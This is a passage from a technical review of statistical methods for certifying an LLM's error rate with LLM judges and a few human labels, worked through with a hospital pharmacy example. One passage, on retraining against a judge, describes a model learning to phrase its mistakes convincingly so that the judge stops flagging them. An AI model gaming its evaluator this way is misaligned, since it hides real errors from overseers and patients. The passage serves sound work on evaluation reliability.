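The theorem applies to binary losses and binary verdicts. The hospital may combine its n human-labelled answers with the N proxy-only ones in any way that gives an unbiased estimate of the risk, but it has to treat the judge as a black box and can't use the text of the questions. Let d again be the share of answers on which the judge and the pharmacist disagree. Then

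if R ≤ d ≤ 0.5, then ρ² ≤ 0.5,

where ρ is again the correlation between true and proxy loss. The effective sample size is therefore at most 2n, no matter how many answers the judge labels.

The condition depends on how the judge's error rate compares with the model's. Dorner and colleagues focus mainly on newly released models, which may be better than any available judge. A hospital has the same problem if its judge is no better at pharmacology than the LLM that answers the questions.

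Suppose each question asks whether two drugs interact, so the answer is yes or no. The LLM and the judge each get 10% of the questions wrong, independently of each other, and the judge flags every answer that differs from its own. This is the 90% accurate judge from the earlier examples, and it multiplies the effective sample size by about 1.64. Half of its flags are false alarms, because when the two models disagree, either is equally likely to be wrong. An unflagged answer has about a 1% chance of being wrong.

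If both error rates equal e, the gain with unlimited proxy labels is

gain = 2[(1 − e)² + e²],

which is twice the share of questions on which the LLM and the judge agree. The gain is 1.81 at an error rate of 5% and 1.96 at 1%. It approaches 2 as both models improve, but half of the flags are still false alarms.

Real models tend to share mistakes, which makes the judge less useful. If the judge gets half of the questions the model misses wrong too, and both error rates are still 10%, the gain falls to 1.25. In the most extreme case that Dorner and colleagues analyse, the judge makes all of the model's mistakes and some others. In a yes-or-no task, such a judge never marks a wrong answer as wrong, and the gain is at most 1.125. With a 90% accurate judge and a 95% accurate model, the gain is about 1.003.

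### Why the gain stops at two

Dorner and colleagues first prove that, for binary verdicts, no unbiased method has a lower variance than PPI with the best proxy weight. They use the Cramér–Rao bound, a general limit on the precision of unbiased estimates. The gain is therefore at most 1/(1 − ρ²). They then use calculus to find the largest possible ρ², but a shorter argument, close to the one they use for graded verdicts, gives the same value.

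1. Let r be the probability that an answer is wrong, given the judge's verdict. It has one value for flagged answers and another for answers that pass. The variance that remains once the verdict is known is E[r(1 − r)], compared with R(1 − R) without a judge, so 1 − ρ² = E[r(1 − r)] / [R(1 − R)].
2. Someone who sees only the verdict and guesses the likelier outcome is wrong with probability r or 1 − r, whichever is smaller. The larger of the two is at least one half, so r(1 − r) is at least half the probability of a wrong guess.
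3. The guesser can follow the judge and be wrong on a share d of the answers, or ignore the judge, call every answer correct and be wrong on a share R. If d is at least R, following the judge is no better than ignoring it, so the best guesser is still wrong on a share R.
4. Therefore E[r(1 − r)] is at least R/2, which makes the gain at most 2(1 − R).

At a risk of 10%, the limit is 1.8. A judge reaches this limit if it flags every wrong answer and an equal number of correct ones.

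The limit holds no matter how often the judge and the pharmacist agree. If the system is wrong on 1% of the answers, a judge that agrees with the pharmacist on 99% can at most double the effective sample size. High agreement doesn't guarantee any gain. Suppose the system is wrong on 5% of the answers and the judge flags 5% at random. The judge then agrees with the pharmacist on 90.5% of the answers and has no bias on average, but its verdicts contain no information. Dorner and colleagues prove that useless judges exist at every agreement rate from 50% up to, but not including, 100%. They suggest looking at balanced agreement instead, which averages the share of wrong answers that the judge flags and the share of correct answers that it passes. For the random judge, this is 50%.

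### Gains on public benchmarks

Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on three benchmarks. For each pair of judge and model, they measured the correlation between true and proxy scores, then calculated the largest gain possible with unlimited proxy labels. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the judge's own answers replaced the answer key. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's preferences replaced the majority vote of human experts. The third benchmark, TruthfulQA, tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

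| Benchmark | Judge and graded model | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Leading models grading one another | Below 2, often far below |
| MMLU | Leading models grading the much weaker Llama-2-7B | Above 2 |
| MT-Bench | GPT-4 grading six chatbots | Below 2, sometimes close to it |
| TruthfulQA | The strongest model tested grading the weakest | Below 2 |

GPT-4 was 84% accurate on MMLU, and its preferences agreed with the experts' on 85% of the MT-Bench comparisons. Neither figure would have led a developer to expect such small savings. On MMLU, the gain stayed below 2 even when GPT-4 graded the somewhat weaker Llama-3-70B, a case that the theorem doesn't cover.

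A judge that is weaker overall might still be stronger in some subjects, so Dorner and colleagues repeated the calculation for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU. When GPT-4 graded two stronger models, Claude and Llama-3.1-405B, the gain was below 2 in every subject. When those models graded GPT-4, the gain exceeded 2 in six subjects with Claude as the judge and in one with Llama-3.1-405B.

Using the proxy's labels without correction would save more human labels, but the results can be badly wrong. When Llama-3-70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU, graded the ten best models on a public leaderboard, its labels scrambled their order. A simulated judge that was only 60% accurate but made its mistakes at random ranked the models almost perfectly.

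All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. More accurate judges won't automatically raise the limit, because the limit depends on the judge's error rate relative to that of the model it grades. If a hospital replaces its LLM and its judge with newer models that each make half as many mistakes, the ratio of their error rates stays the same.

### Judges with an advantage

A judge can be more accurate than the model it grades, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. The judge might have a reference answer, search a drug database or use more computation on each question. Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that larger savings are possible if evaluation is much easier than the task itself or if there is plenty of data for training a specialised judge. They also point out that many organisations use weaker models to save money, and a stronger model can grade those.

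An extension of the theorem covers such judges. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε at most 1, it can multiply the effective sample size by at most 2/ε. For a judge with a quarter of the model's error rate, the limit is 8.

The actual gain is usually well below this limit. Suppose the hospital's LLM is wrong on 6% of the answers and a judge with a drug database misjudges 1.5% of them. With binary verdicts, the gain is about 3.8 if all the judge's mistakes are missed errors and about 4.7 if they are all false alarms.

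Graded verdicts can contain more information than right-or-wrong ones. Suppose the same judge marks 3% of the answers as uncertain, and half of those are wrong. It judges all the others correctly. If it had to call every answer right or wrong, it would still misjudge 1.5% of them. But if the hospital gives the uncertain answers a proxy loss of 0.5, the gain rises to 7.5, because the judge has separated the doubtful cases from the clear ones.

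Dorner and colleagues extend the factor-of-two limit to graded verdicts, but they prove it only for PPI, not for every unbiased method. The extension converts each verdict into the actual probability that the answer is right, and requires that these probabilities are no more accurate, on average, than the model being graded. They tested this on MMLU with Llama-3.1-405B as the judge, using the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. Graded verdicts always gave a larger gain than binary ones. The gain stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5, which is stronger than the judge, and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which are slightly weaker. It slightly exceeded 2 for Llama-3-70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge.

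The theorem assumes that people label a uniform random sample, so neither extension covers targeted labelling, which can add to the savings.

A judge may also lose its advantage when the system abstains. Suppose the judge catches 80% of wrong answers and flags 5% of correct ones. If the LLM answers every question and is wrong on 20%, the judge disagrees with the pharmacist on 8% of the answers, and the gain is about 2.3. At a strict threshold, the LLM might be wrong on only 5% of the answers it gives. If the judge's two rates stay the same, it disagrees with the pharmacist on 5.75% of these answers, more than the LLM gets wrong, and the gain falls to about 1.5. Risk control is a search for thresholds at which the system makes few mistakes, and few judges are more accurate than the system at those thresholds.

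### A minimum number of labels

A second limit needs no published theorem, only simple arithmetic, and it applies even to a perfect judge. Suppose the judge passes every answer, and the pharmacist agrees with it on all n answers in a random sample. The judge may be right about everything. But it is also possible that a share p of all answers are wrong in ways the judge can't detect. If these answers look like all the others, the sample contains none of them with probability

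(1 − p)ⁿ.

The hospital can't tell these two situations apart if the sample contains no hidden errors. A procedure that certifies the flawless system with probability c therefore certifies the flawed one with probability at least c(1 − p)ⁿ. If p is just above α, the probability of certifying the flawed system must not exceed δ.

At α = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and n = 100, (1 − p)ⁿ is about 0.37, so a valid procedure can certify a flawless system at most 27% of the time, even if the judge is perfect and has labelled millions of answers. To certify it almost surely, the hospital needs about 230 labels, enough that 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.1. It would need the same number using the Clopper–Pearson bound without a judge.

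A judge can save labels if it finds errors. Suppose that the judge is perfect and the true risk R is above zero. The hospital already knows about the errors the judge has flagged, so it only has to rule out hidden errors in more than a share α − R of the answers. The minimum is then

n = ln(1/δ) / [−ln(1 − (α − R))], or roughly ln(1/δ)/(α − R).

The table compares this minimum with the approximate number of labels that an ideal betting test needs without a judge, at δ = 0.1.

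| Risk limit α | True risk R | Labels without a judge | Minimum with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 22 | 22 |
| 10% | 5% | 140 | 45 |
| 10% | 8% | 970 | 114 |
| 1% | 0% | 230 | 230 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1,490 | 460 |

A perfect judge is most useful when the true risk is close to the limit. Halving the distance between them can quadruple the number of human labels needed without a judge, but it only doubles the minimum needed with a perfect one. If the true risk is 8% and the limit is 10%, a perfect judge could reduce the number of human labels by a factor of up to 8.5.

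Labelling one answer at a time doesn't avoid the minimum. A sequential test may stop early in some runs, but if it always certifies the flawless system in the end, it still needs about 230 labels on average at a 1% limit. Better proxy weights don't help either, because the argument applies to every valid procedure. The hospital could use fewer labels only if it had outside evidence that its judge misses few errors.

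That evidence would have to apply to the model being tested. Dorner and colleagues note that a judge's bias can vary greatly between models, so users have to estimate it again for each one. If the hospital replaces its LLM, the pharmacist's labels for the old model's answers may not show how often the judge misses the new model's errors.

### Early metrics and noisy human labels

Well before LLM judges existed, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, used control variates to combine human ratings with automatic metrics, which score a text by its similarity to a reference text. Their method is essentially PPI with a tuned weight. They collected about 10,000 human judgments of machine-written summaries and answers to questions, and found that the metrics reduced the cost of evaluation by only 7% to 13%.

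One reason was that the metrics couldn't reliably tell good outputs from bad ones. Systems' average scores on ROUGE-L, a word-overlap metric, matched human ratings well, but for the individual answers of one system, the correlation with human ratings was only 0.31. In the question-answering data, 56% of the distinct answers were correct but had a ROUGE-L score below 0.5, often because they were worded differently from the reference. A metric that ranks whole systems correctly may therefore still save few labels.

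The other reason was disagreement among the human raters. Let γ be the variance between ratings of the same output, divided by the variance in quality between outputs. Chaganty and colleagues show that the gain is then

gain = (1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ),

where ρ is the correlation between the metric and the average rating that many people would give. Without noise, the formula reduces to 1/(1 − ρ²), and halving the number of labels requires a correlation of at least 0.707. For the correctness of answers, γ was about 0.95. At that level of noise, the correlation would have to be about 0.99, and even a perfect metric would give a gain of only about 2.05.

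Chaganty and colleagues estimate that, across their tasks, a perfect metric would have given a gain of around 3, and perfectly consistent human ratings with the existing metrics around 1.5. Better instructions for the raters can help. When the researchers asked people to correct the summaries and counted the edits, instead of asking for a score from 1 to 3, γ fell from 1.00 to 0.36. However, each edited summary cost about $0.40, compared with $0.15 for a rating.

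A hospital whose pharmacists disagree about borderline answers has the same problem. The judge can't predict which pharmacist will check an answer or how strict that pharmacist will be. The hospital may therefore gain more from writing clear criteria for what counts as a wrong answer than from using a better judge.

### Choosing compressed models and prompts

Park and colleagues tested R-AutoEval+, which learns the proxy weight during the test, on two practical problems. In the first, a developer wants to compress Llama-3.1-8B by storing its weights at lower numerical precision without losing too much accuracy on TriviaQA. The loss measures how much worse the compressed model performs than the original, and its expected value must be at most α = 0.1, with δ = 0.1. The procedure tests the versions from largest to smallest and selects the last one it certifies.

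The judge was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Park and colleagues varied its quality by running it at full precision (16 bits per weight) and at averages of 6 and 4 bits per weight. They used between 100 and 300 human-labelled questions, with three proxy-only questions for each human-labelled one, and repeated the experiment 100 times.

With the 16-bit and 6-bit judges, R-AutoEval+ selected smaller models than the test using only human labels and the full-weight test. With the 4-bit judge, it did about as well as the human-only test. All three methods kept the loss within the limit. In a related experiment with 150 labels and 500 repetitions, the full-weight test sometimes chose a larger model than the human-only test. Choosing by average loss without a safety margin led to models whose loss exceeded the limit, whether the average came from human labels or the judge.

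In the second problem, the developer wants the shortest of 25 prompt templates that keeps the error rate low enough on a collection of short text tasks. Park and colleagues used 200 human-labelled examples, nine proxy-only examples for each of these, and a Bonferroni correction for the 25 candidates. They varied the judge's quality by giving it between one and seven worked examples. R-AutoEval+ chose shorter prompts than either other method at every level of judge quality. But the researchers set the risk limit at the lowest value for which the full-weight test with the best judge could certify any prompt. This probably favoured the methods that use a judge, because a test using human labels alone may certify no prompt at such a limit and then has to use the longest one.

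These experiments measure the benefit in model size and prompt length, and Park and colleagues don't report how many human labels the judge saved. They also had only three proxy-only questions for each human label, which limits the gain under the variance formula to at most 4 for a perfect judge and 1.6 for one with ρ² = 0.5. The judge was much larger than the models it graded, so it probably had a lower error rate. A developer who wants to certify the best available model would not have that advantage.

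### Estimating the judge's error rates

Error-rate modelling uses the pharmacist's labels differently. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, first use the labels to estimate the share of wrong answers that the judge flags, t, and the share of correct answers that it flags, f. They then convert the risk limit into a limit on the share of all answers that the judge may flag:

α′ = f + (t − f)α.

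If the judge flags 90% of wrong answers (t) and 10% of correct ones (f), a 10% limit on risk corresponds to an 18% limit on the flag rate. The system passes if its flag rate in the large sample is below 18% by a margin that covers the uncertainty in t, f and the flag rate.

Feng and colleagues compared this noisy test with a test using human labels alone, several versions of PPI, and an ideal "oracle" test that uses the exact values of t and f. They used two datasets for detecting toxic comments, Jigsaw and Hate Speech Offensive, where Llama-3.1-8B judged the verdicts of two small classifiers. On a third dataset, SafeRLHF, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B judged whether a chatbot's responses were safe. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times and allowed a 5% rate of false passes.

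All the methods kept false passes close to the permitted rate. The noisy test had much more power than human labels alone when the judge was reliable, but less when it wasn't. PPI was usually more powerful than the noisy test, especially with poor judges. The oracle test did best, and Feng and colleagues call its advantage over the practical tests the oracle gap.

The variance formulas explain these results. When the true risk is close to the limit and N is very large, the noisy test has an effective sample size of nρ²/(1 − ρ²), whereas PPI with the best weight has n/(1 − ρ²), which is exactly n more. The noisy test uses the pharmacist's labels only to assess the judge. PPI also uses the share of wrong answers among those labels, which by itself estimates the risk with an effective sample size of n.

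The table gives effective sample sizes for the three judges that flip labels at random, at a risk of 10% and with 100 human labels and 10,000 proxy labels. The oracle test uses only the judge's verdicts.

| Judge's accuracy | PPI, best weight | Noisy test | Oracle test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 896 | 796 | about 9,000 |
| 90% | 163 | 63 | about 3,900 |
| 70% | 107 | 7 | about 640 |

The noisy test is better than using human labels alone only if ρ² is greater than one half. Dorner and colleagues prove that this can't happen when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. Feng and colleagues find that the judge has to be even better when the true risk is well below the limit, partly because the labelled sample then contains few wrong answers from which to estimate t.

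The oracle column shows how much it would help to know the judge's error rates in advance. With a 90% accurate judge, 10,000 verdicts would be worth about 3,900 pharmacist labels, even though the pharmacist checked no answers. Feng and colleagues suggest that users could close part of the gap by labelling more items or by using prior knowledge to set limits on t and f. Such limits help only if they are correct for the model and threshold being tested.

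Feng and colleagues accept the loss of power because their method shows users how the judge errs, which can help them choose a better one. But the hospital can calculate the same two rates from its labelled sample and still use PPI for the test. It has to choose the judge on separate data, as Feng and colleagues also recommend.

Feng and colleagues call their control of false passes a finite-sample guarantee, but their theorem is weaker. It limits the probability of a false pass to the chosen level plus an error term that shrinks as the samples grow. This term depends partly on the number of wrong answers in the labelled sample. With 100 labels and a risk of 5%, about five answers are wrong, so the theorem guarantees very little. They acknowledge that the normal approximation may be inaccurate when failures are rare.

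One of their examples from the hate-speech data shows how the test can pass a classifier that it should reject. The classifier was wrong on 41% of the comments, above the limit of 30%. In a sample of 25 human labels, the judge flagged all 8 wrong verdicts but also 9 of the 17 correct ones, so the estimate of f was 53%. This raised the limit on flags to 67%, and the classifier passed because the judge flagged only 44.7% of the large sample. If the judge caught every error, that flag rate implies that f was only about 6%. The limit on flags would then have been near 34%, and the classifier would have failed. The test that used only the 25 human labels correctly rejected the classifier.

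## When the labelled sample stops representing deployment

The guarantees so far assume that all questions come from one distribution, that the LLM and the judge stay fixed, and that the pharmacist's verdicts are correct. A hospital that calibrates once and then uses the system for years can easily violate any of these assumptions.

### Labelled answers that are easier than the rest

Suppose the pharmacist labelled 100 answers from a teaching file of only routine questions, while a quarter of the questions in real use concern rare drugs. The judge raises no false alarms. The table gives its results as shares of all answers in each group.

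| Questions | Share in use | Wrong and flagged | Wrong and missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 75% | 4% | 1% |
| Rare drugs | 25% | 8% | 20% |
| All | 100% | 5% | 5.75% |

The true risk is 10.75%, above the limit of 10%. The judge flags 5% of the 10,000 proxy-only answers, which come from real use. The rectifier, estimated from the routine questions, adds only about 1 percentage point, so the corrected estimate is about 6%. These rates are the same as in the worked example for the clipped procedure, so the hospital certifies this unsafe threshold in about 73% of samples. With 100 labels drawn at random from real use, it would do so in about 2%. Adding more labels from the teaching file makes a false pass more likely, and with 1,000 of them it is nearly certain.

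The proof that the estimate is unbiased, which Einbinder and colleagues use for risk control, cancels the expected proxy loss on the labelled items against the expected proxy loss on the others. If the labelled items come from a distribution P and all other items from Q, the two no longer cancel, and the error is

E[R̂(w)] − R = E_P[L − wL̃] − E_Q[L − wL̃].

At full weight, the bias is the judge's average error on the labelled answers minus its average error in real use, or 1% − 5.75% = −4.75 percentage points. The pharmacist's labels alone would give a bias of −5.75 points. Adding the judge corrects only the part of the shift that changes how often it flags answers.

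Ordinary working practices produce such samples. If the pharmacist reviews only answers that the judge has flagged, the labels can reveal false alarms but never a missed error, so the rectifier can only lower the estimate. *A Unified Framework for Inference with General Missingness Patterns* (2025) points out that the standard PPI estimator assumes labels are missing completely at random. According to *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), PPI doesn't cover cases where past decisions determined which outcomes anyone observed. That paper combines an outcome model with weights based on each item's chance of having a label, assuming that recorded features explain which items have one. Song and colleagues found that when labelling depends on the unseen loss itself, every method they examined was biased, including using the labels alone.

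Error-rate modelling can stay accurate under one kind of shift that biases PPI. Suppose the error rate is 5% in the labelled sample and 12% in real use, but in both settings the judge flags 80% of wrong answers and 1% of correct ones. The judge flags 10.48% of answers in real use. PPI adds a rectifier of 0.05 percentage points and estimates a risk of 10.5%. Error-rate modelling instead uses the formula R = (flag rate − f)/(t − f), where t is the share of wrong answers that the judge flags and f is the share of correct answers that it flags. This gives (0.1048 − 0.01)/(0.8 − 0.01), which is exactly 12%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends the formula because developers often collect calibration labels in advance and keep them fixed. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) acknowledges this advantage but finds the approach much less label-efficient than calibrating on graded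 judge scores.

The formula requires the judge's error rates to stay the same. In the rare-drug example they don't, because the judge catches four fifths of the errors on routine questions but only two sevenths of those on rare drugs. With the routine rate, the formula gives 0.05/0.8, or 6.25%, which is almost as wrong as the PPI estimate.

### Reweighting when only the inputs change

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) deals with the case where the mix of inputs changes but the distribution of true labels for a given input does not. For the hospital, this means that clinicians ask about rare drugs more often, while the LLM's error rate on any particular kind of question stays the same. The correction uses the density ratio v(x), which is how common an input is in real use divided by how common it is in the labelled sample. For any quantity h,

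E_P[v(X) h] = E_Q[h].

Angelopoulos and colleagues apply this to PPI by multiplying each labelled item's contribution to the rectifier by v(x). Suppose 5% of the labelled answers concern rare drugs, instead of none. The ratio v(x) is then 0.25/0.05 = 5 for these answers and 0.75/0.95 = 0.79 for routine ones. The expected value of the rectifier is 1.95% without weighting and 5.75%, the correct value, with it. If the labelled sample can't contain any rare-drug answers, the ratio for them is infinite and no weighting can help.

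Reweighting increases the variance because a few answers now stand for many. In this example, the 100 weighted labels estimate the judge's bias about as precisely as 21 labels drawn at random from real use, so if the hospital can still draw a random sample, it could label 21 new answers instead. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss of precision in a simulated audit that estimated a model's accuracy from 200 labels spread over groups with different confidence scores. The typical error after weighting was 4.56 percentage points when every group received about the same number of labels, compared with 2.46 when the number was proportional to group size.

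Finite-sample bounds also have to allow for the largest weight, B. One can keep each labelled item with probability v(x)/B, which turns the old sample into a smaller random sample from real use. With B = 5, about 20 of the 100 labels remain, too few for the clipped procedure to certify any threshold at a 10% limit. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) proves a bound for weighted prediction sets that depends mainly on the average weight over the share α of future inputs where the weight is highest. In the paper's example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the calibration data and about 1% of future inputs, so B is 21. At α = 5%, the average weight is only 5.2, and the sample shrinks by that factor instead of 21. This doesn't help the hospital, because rare-drug questions make up more than 10% of its inputs, so the average weight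 is still 5.

The precision lost to weighting matters much less when the weights apply to the proxy labels. *Multi-Source Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) considers labelled data from the target population and proxy-only data from another one. It weights the proxy losses and leaves the rectifier unweighted. With 10,000 proxy losses, the hospital could tolerate losing four fifths of their precision.

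In practice, the hospital has to estimate the ratio. If it uses v̂ instead of v, the expected rectifier is off by

E_P[(v̂ − v)(L − L̃)].

Suppose the hospital believes that rare drugs account for 15% of questions when the true share is 25%. The weighted rectifier is then 3.85% instead of 5.75%, and the estimated risk is 8.85%, below the limit. With enough labels, the hospital will certify the unsafe threshold. Pournaderi cites a general result that an estimated ratio lowers average coverage by at most half its mean absolute error. In this example, the largest possible reduction is 10 percentage points.

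A common way to estimate the ratio is to train a classifier to distinguish the two sets of inputs and convert its probabilities into odds. *KMM-CP* (2026) proves that this can go badly wrong where labelled inputs are rare. With equal numbers from both sets, a probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 99 and a probability of 0.999 gives 999, so a small change in the probability can change the weight about tenfold. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) avoids extreme weights by learning a ratio with a maximum value. But *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that cutting off large weights generally biases the risk estimate, and its own finite-sample result assumes a known ratio. Pournaderi gives an exact guarantee for users who know an interval that contains the ratio. A hospital that knows roughly how its questions divide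 by drug may be able to provide one.

Even weighting by the true ratio can't correct for a change in what counts as a right answer. If a new guideline declares last year's standard dose unsafe, the questions may look the same as before. Every weight would then be 1, and the old labels for answers recommending that dose would still be wrong.

### Monitoring the risk after deployment

Kotte tested thresholds calibrated on one dataset as the only safeguard on another. The error rate exceeded the target on 14 of 16 transfers. Adjusting the threshold after each observed loss didn't help on these transfers, although it reduced violations from 60% to 4% when the data changed gradually. A monitor with access to every true loss certified none of the 16 transfers.

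A hospital can't check every answer, but it can keep labelling a few. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) introduced a monitor that uses true labels alone and ignores changes that do little harm. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, added proxy labels. Their monitor tracks the running risk, the average of the true risks in all rounds since deployment:

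R̄ₜ = (R₁ + … + Rₜ)/t.

It works as follows.

1. Before deployment, compute an upper bound U₀ on the original risk R₀ with failure probability δ₁, using the betting bound on corrected losses.
2. In each round, collect a few human-labelled answers and a larger number of proxy-only ones, and compute the PPI estimate of that round's risk. The proxy weight may depend only on earlier rounds.
3. Average the estimates so far and subtract a margin to get a lower bound Bₜ on the running risk. The margin comes from a sequential inequality, so the probability that the bound ever fails is at most δ₂.
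4. Raise an alarm if Bₜ exceeds U₀ plus a tolerance chosen in advance.

If the running risk never exceeds R₀ plus the tolerance, an alarm can only happen if at least one of the two bounds fails, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ₁ + δ₂. This holds regardless of the judge's quality and of how the data change between rounds. But within each round, the labelled and proxy-only answers must come from the same distribution, so the pharmacist must check a random sample every round.

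A hospital that has promised a fixed limit can compare Bₜ with α directly. It then doesn't need U₀ and can use all of δ for the lower bound.

The alarm is not guaranteed to come quickly, partly because the monitor tracks a running average. If the risk is 5% for 1,000 rounds and then jumps to 15%, the running risk passes 10% only after another 1,000 rounds, so even a monitor with perfect information would take that long to raise an alarm. The margin adds to this delay. Zhang and colleagues analyse the delay only approximately, for binary losses and a harmful shift present from the first round. In this analysis, the proxy speeds up detection only if it reduces the variance enough to make up for the wider range of the corrected estimates.

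In the experiments, each round had one true label and 15 unlabelled items, and the total failure probability was 0.25. The first task was image classification with gradually increasing noise. The second was question answering by a 2-billion-parameter model that began to receive harder questions at round 200. The rounds in the table are approximate.

| Task | Risk passes the limit | Alarm with proxy labels | Alarm with true labels only |
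|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 600 | 760 | 800 |
| Question answering | 280 | 500 | 530 |

A monitor that used no true labels raised no alarm on the image task in the period tested. On question answering, a better labeller led to earlier alarms. With learned proxy weights, the average alarm came at round 509 with a 3-billion-parameter labeller and at round 450 with GPT-4.1. Alarms came 11 to 21 rounds earlier with learned weights than with full weight. The false-alarm rate stayed below its target.

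The proxy therefore shortened the delay in the main question-answering test from about 250 rounds to 220. In those 220 rounds, the system received about 3,500 questions while its running risk was above the tolerated level. A hospital would probably want a failure probability well below 0.25, which would delay the alarm further.

The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence of safety, because monitoring treats the system as acceptable until there is evidence against it. Calibration requires evidence that a threshold is safe before it is used. The hospital has to recalibrate regularly on a recent random sample to keep the original kind of guarantee. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) combines calibration with monitoring. It certifies a separate threshold for each known type of input and switches to a cautious threshold after an alarm or when an input fits no known type.

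### A new judge

The rectifier measures the errors of one judge on the answers of one system. Suppose the old judge flagged 5% of answers and missed errors in another 1%, while its replacement flags 3% and misses errors in another 3%. If the hospital adds the old 1-point rectifier to the new judge's flag rate, it gets 4% instead of the true 6%.

The hospital can replace the judge without collecting new human labels, because the pharmacist's verdicts on the old answers are still true. It runs the new judge on the same 100 labelled answers and the 10,000 others, then computes a new rectifier. This is valid only if nobody used those 100 labels to choose or improve the new judge. If the hospital expects ten updates, it also needs a Bonferroni correction, testing each update at a level of 0.01.

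When a provider changes a model, it may not be obvious how the model's verdicts will change. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals.

- Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation.
- Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a specially constructed test set, but the difference on the wider pool was small and could have been due to chance.
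- Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each. Compared with version 3.1, 59% of the top 30% changed.

The third judge would be almost useless as a proxy for this task. The guarantee would still hold after the hospital recomputed the rectifier, but nearly all the information would come from the human labels. The same version could still distinguish good work from bad on code reviews, so testing a judge in one field doesn't show whether it works in another.

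Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls on a fixed set of items before a new version goes into use. It checks whether the scores have collapsed, then whether their order has changed more than it does between repeated runs of one version, and then whether they have all moved up or down. Zhang and Yang set the cut-offs after seeing part of their data, but the audit gave the expected diagnoses on two later pairs of models. The hospital could use such an audit to detect a change but would still have to recompute the rectifier.

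### A new or retrained system

If the hospital replaces the LLM, the pharmacist has to label the new system's answers to a random sample of current questions.

Error-rate modelling can get around this if the judge's two error rates are the same for both systems, but Fiedler shows that relying on this is risky. Any change in t, the share of wrong answers that the judge flags, or f, the share of correct answers that it flags, causes an error in the risk estimate, and dividing by t − f makes that error larger. Suppose t is 50% for both systems, but f was 20% for the old system and is 17% for the new one, whose true risk is 10%. The judge flags 20.3% of the new system's answers, so the formula with the old rates gives a risk of (0.203 − 0.2)/(0.5 − 0.2), or 1%.

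Fiedler compared two small models' answers to multiple-choice biology questions. For one judge, t − f was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. A comparison that used the same error rates for both models confidently favoured the worse one. The rates were more stable across models on mathematics questions. However, the hospital needs human labels for both systems to check whether the rates are stable, which reduces the saving.

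Training the system on the judge's verdicts is more dangerous than an ordinary update, because it rewards errors that the judge misses. Suppose the judge flags 5% of answers, all of them wrong, and misses errors in another 1%. The hospital retrains the LLM until the judge flags nothing. With the old rectifier, the estimated risk falls from 6% to 1%. That is correct if the LLM learned to answer the flagged questions properly, but if it only learned to phrase its mistakes more convincingly, the risk is still 6%. The judge's verdicts are the same in both cases. Generating several drafts and selecting the one the judge scores highest creates the same problem without retraining.

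Zhang and Yang found no moderate or large effect of this kind in proposals revised over six rounds to suit a particular judge. Each round started without memory of the earlier ones, so the result doesn't cover longer optimisation or training. The safe procedure is to finish tuning, freeze the system, and then have the pharmacist label a new random sample that isn't used for further tuning.

### When the experts are wrong

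All the methods treat the pharmacist's verdict as the truth. Let H be the loss according to the pharmacist, R_H its expected value, and η the share of answers on which the pharmacist is wrong. For a binary loss,

R = R_H + P(L = 1, H = 0) − P(L = 0, H = 1).

The two probabilities add up to η, so R is at most R_H + η. A procedure that certifies R_H ≤ α therefore certifies only that the true risk is at most α + η. To guarantee α, the hospital has to lower the limit on R_H to α − η, as with proxy labels of bounded error.

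The actual effect depends on the kind of mistake. If the pharmacist reverses the true verdict with probability η, independently of everything else, then

R_H = η + (1 − 2η)R.

The table gives the consequences for α = 10% and η = 3%.

| The pharmacist's mistakes | True risk when R_H is 10% | Limit on R_H that keeps the true risk at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| All missed errors | 13% | 7% |
| Random reversals | 7.4% | 12.4% |
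| All false alarms | 7% | 13% |

Most answers are correct, so if the pharmacist makes labelling mistakes at random, most of them are false alarms, which make the test stricter than it needs to be. The dangerous mistake is overlooking a subtle error in a fluent answer. Without evidence about whether the mistakes are mostly false alarms or missed errors, the hospital has to use 7%.

Neither more labels nor a better judge reduces this error. If the judge correctly flags an answer that the pharmacist wrongly accepts, the rectifier counts the flag as a false alarm and removes it. Choi and colleagues point out that error rates estimated from such labels measure the judge's agreement with the human annotator instead of its accuracy.

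They show how to correct the estimate if the pharmacist's own error rates are known. If the pharmacist rejects a share t_H of wrong answers and a share f_H of correct ones, then

R = (R_H − f_H)/(t_H − f_H).

Estimating these rates requires adjudicated answers, meaning answers that a panel or a longer investigation has settled as right or wrong. Suppose the hospital adjudicates 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong, and the true rates are 80% and 1%. By Choi and colleagues' variance formula, uncertainty about the two rates alone then gives the risk estimate a standard deviation of about two percentage points, no matter how many other answers the pharmacist checks. Correcting the judge's error rates in the same way also requires the judge's and pharmacist's mistakes to be independent, given the answer's true status. Subtle errors that both miss would violate this assumption. Choi and colleagues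 provide formulas for human error but did not measure it, because their experiments used benchmarks with answer keys.

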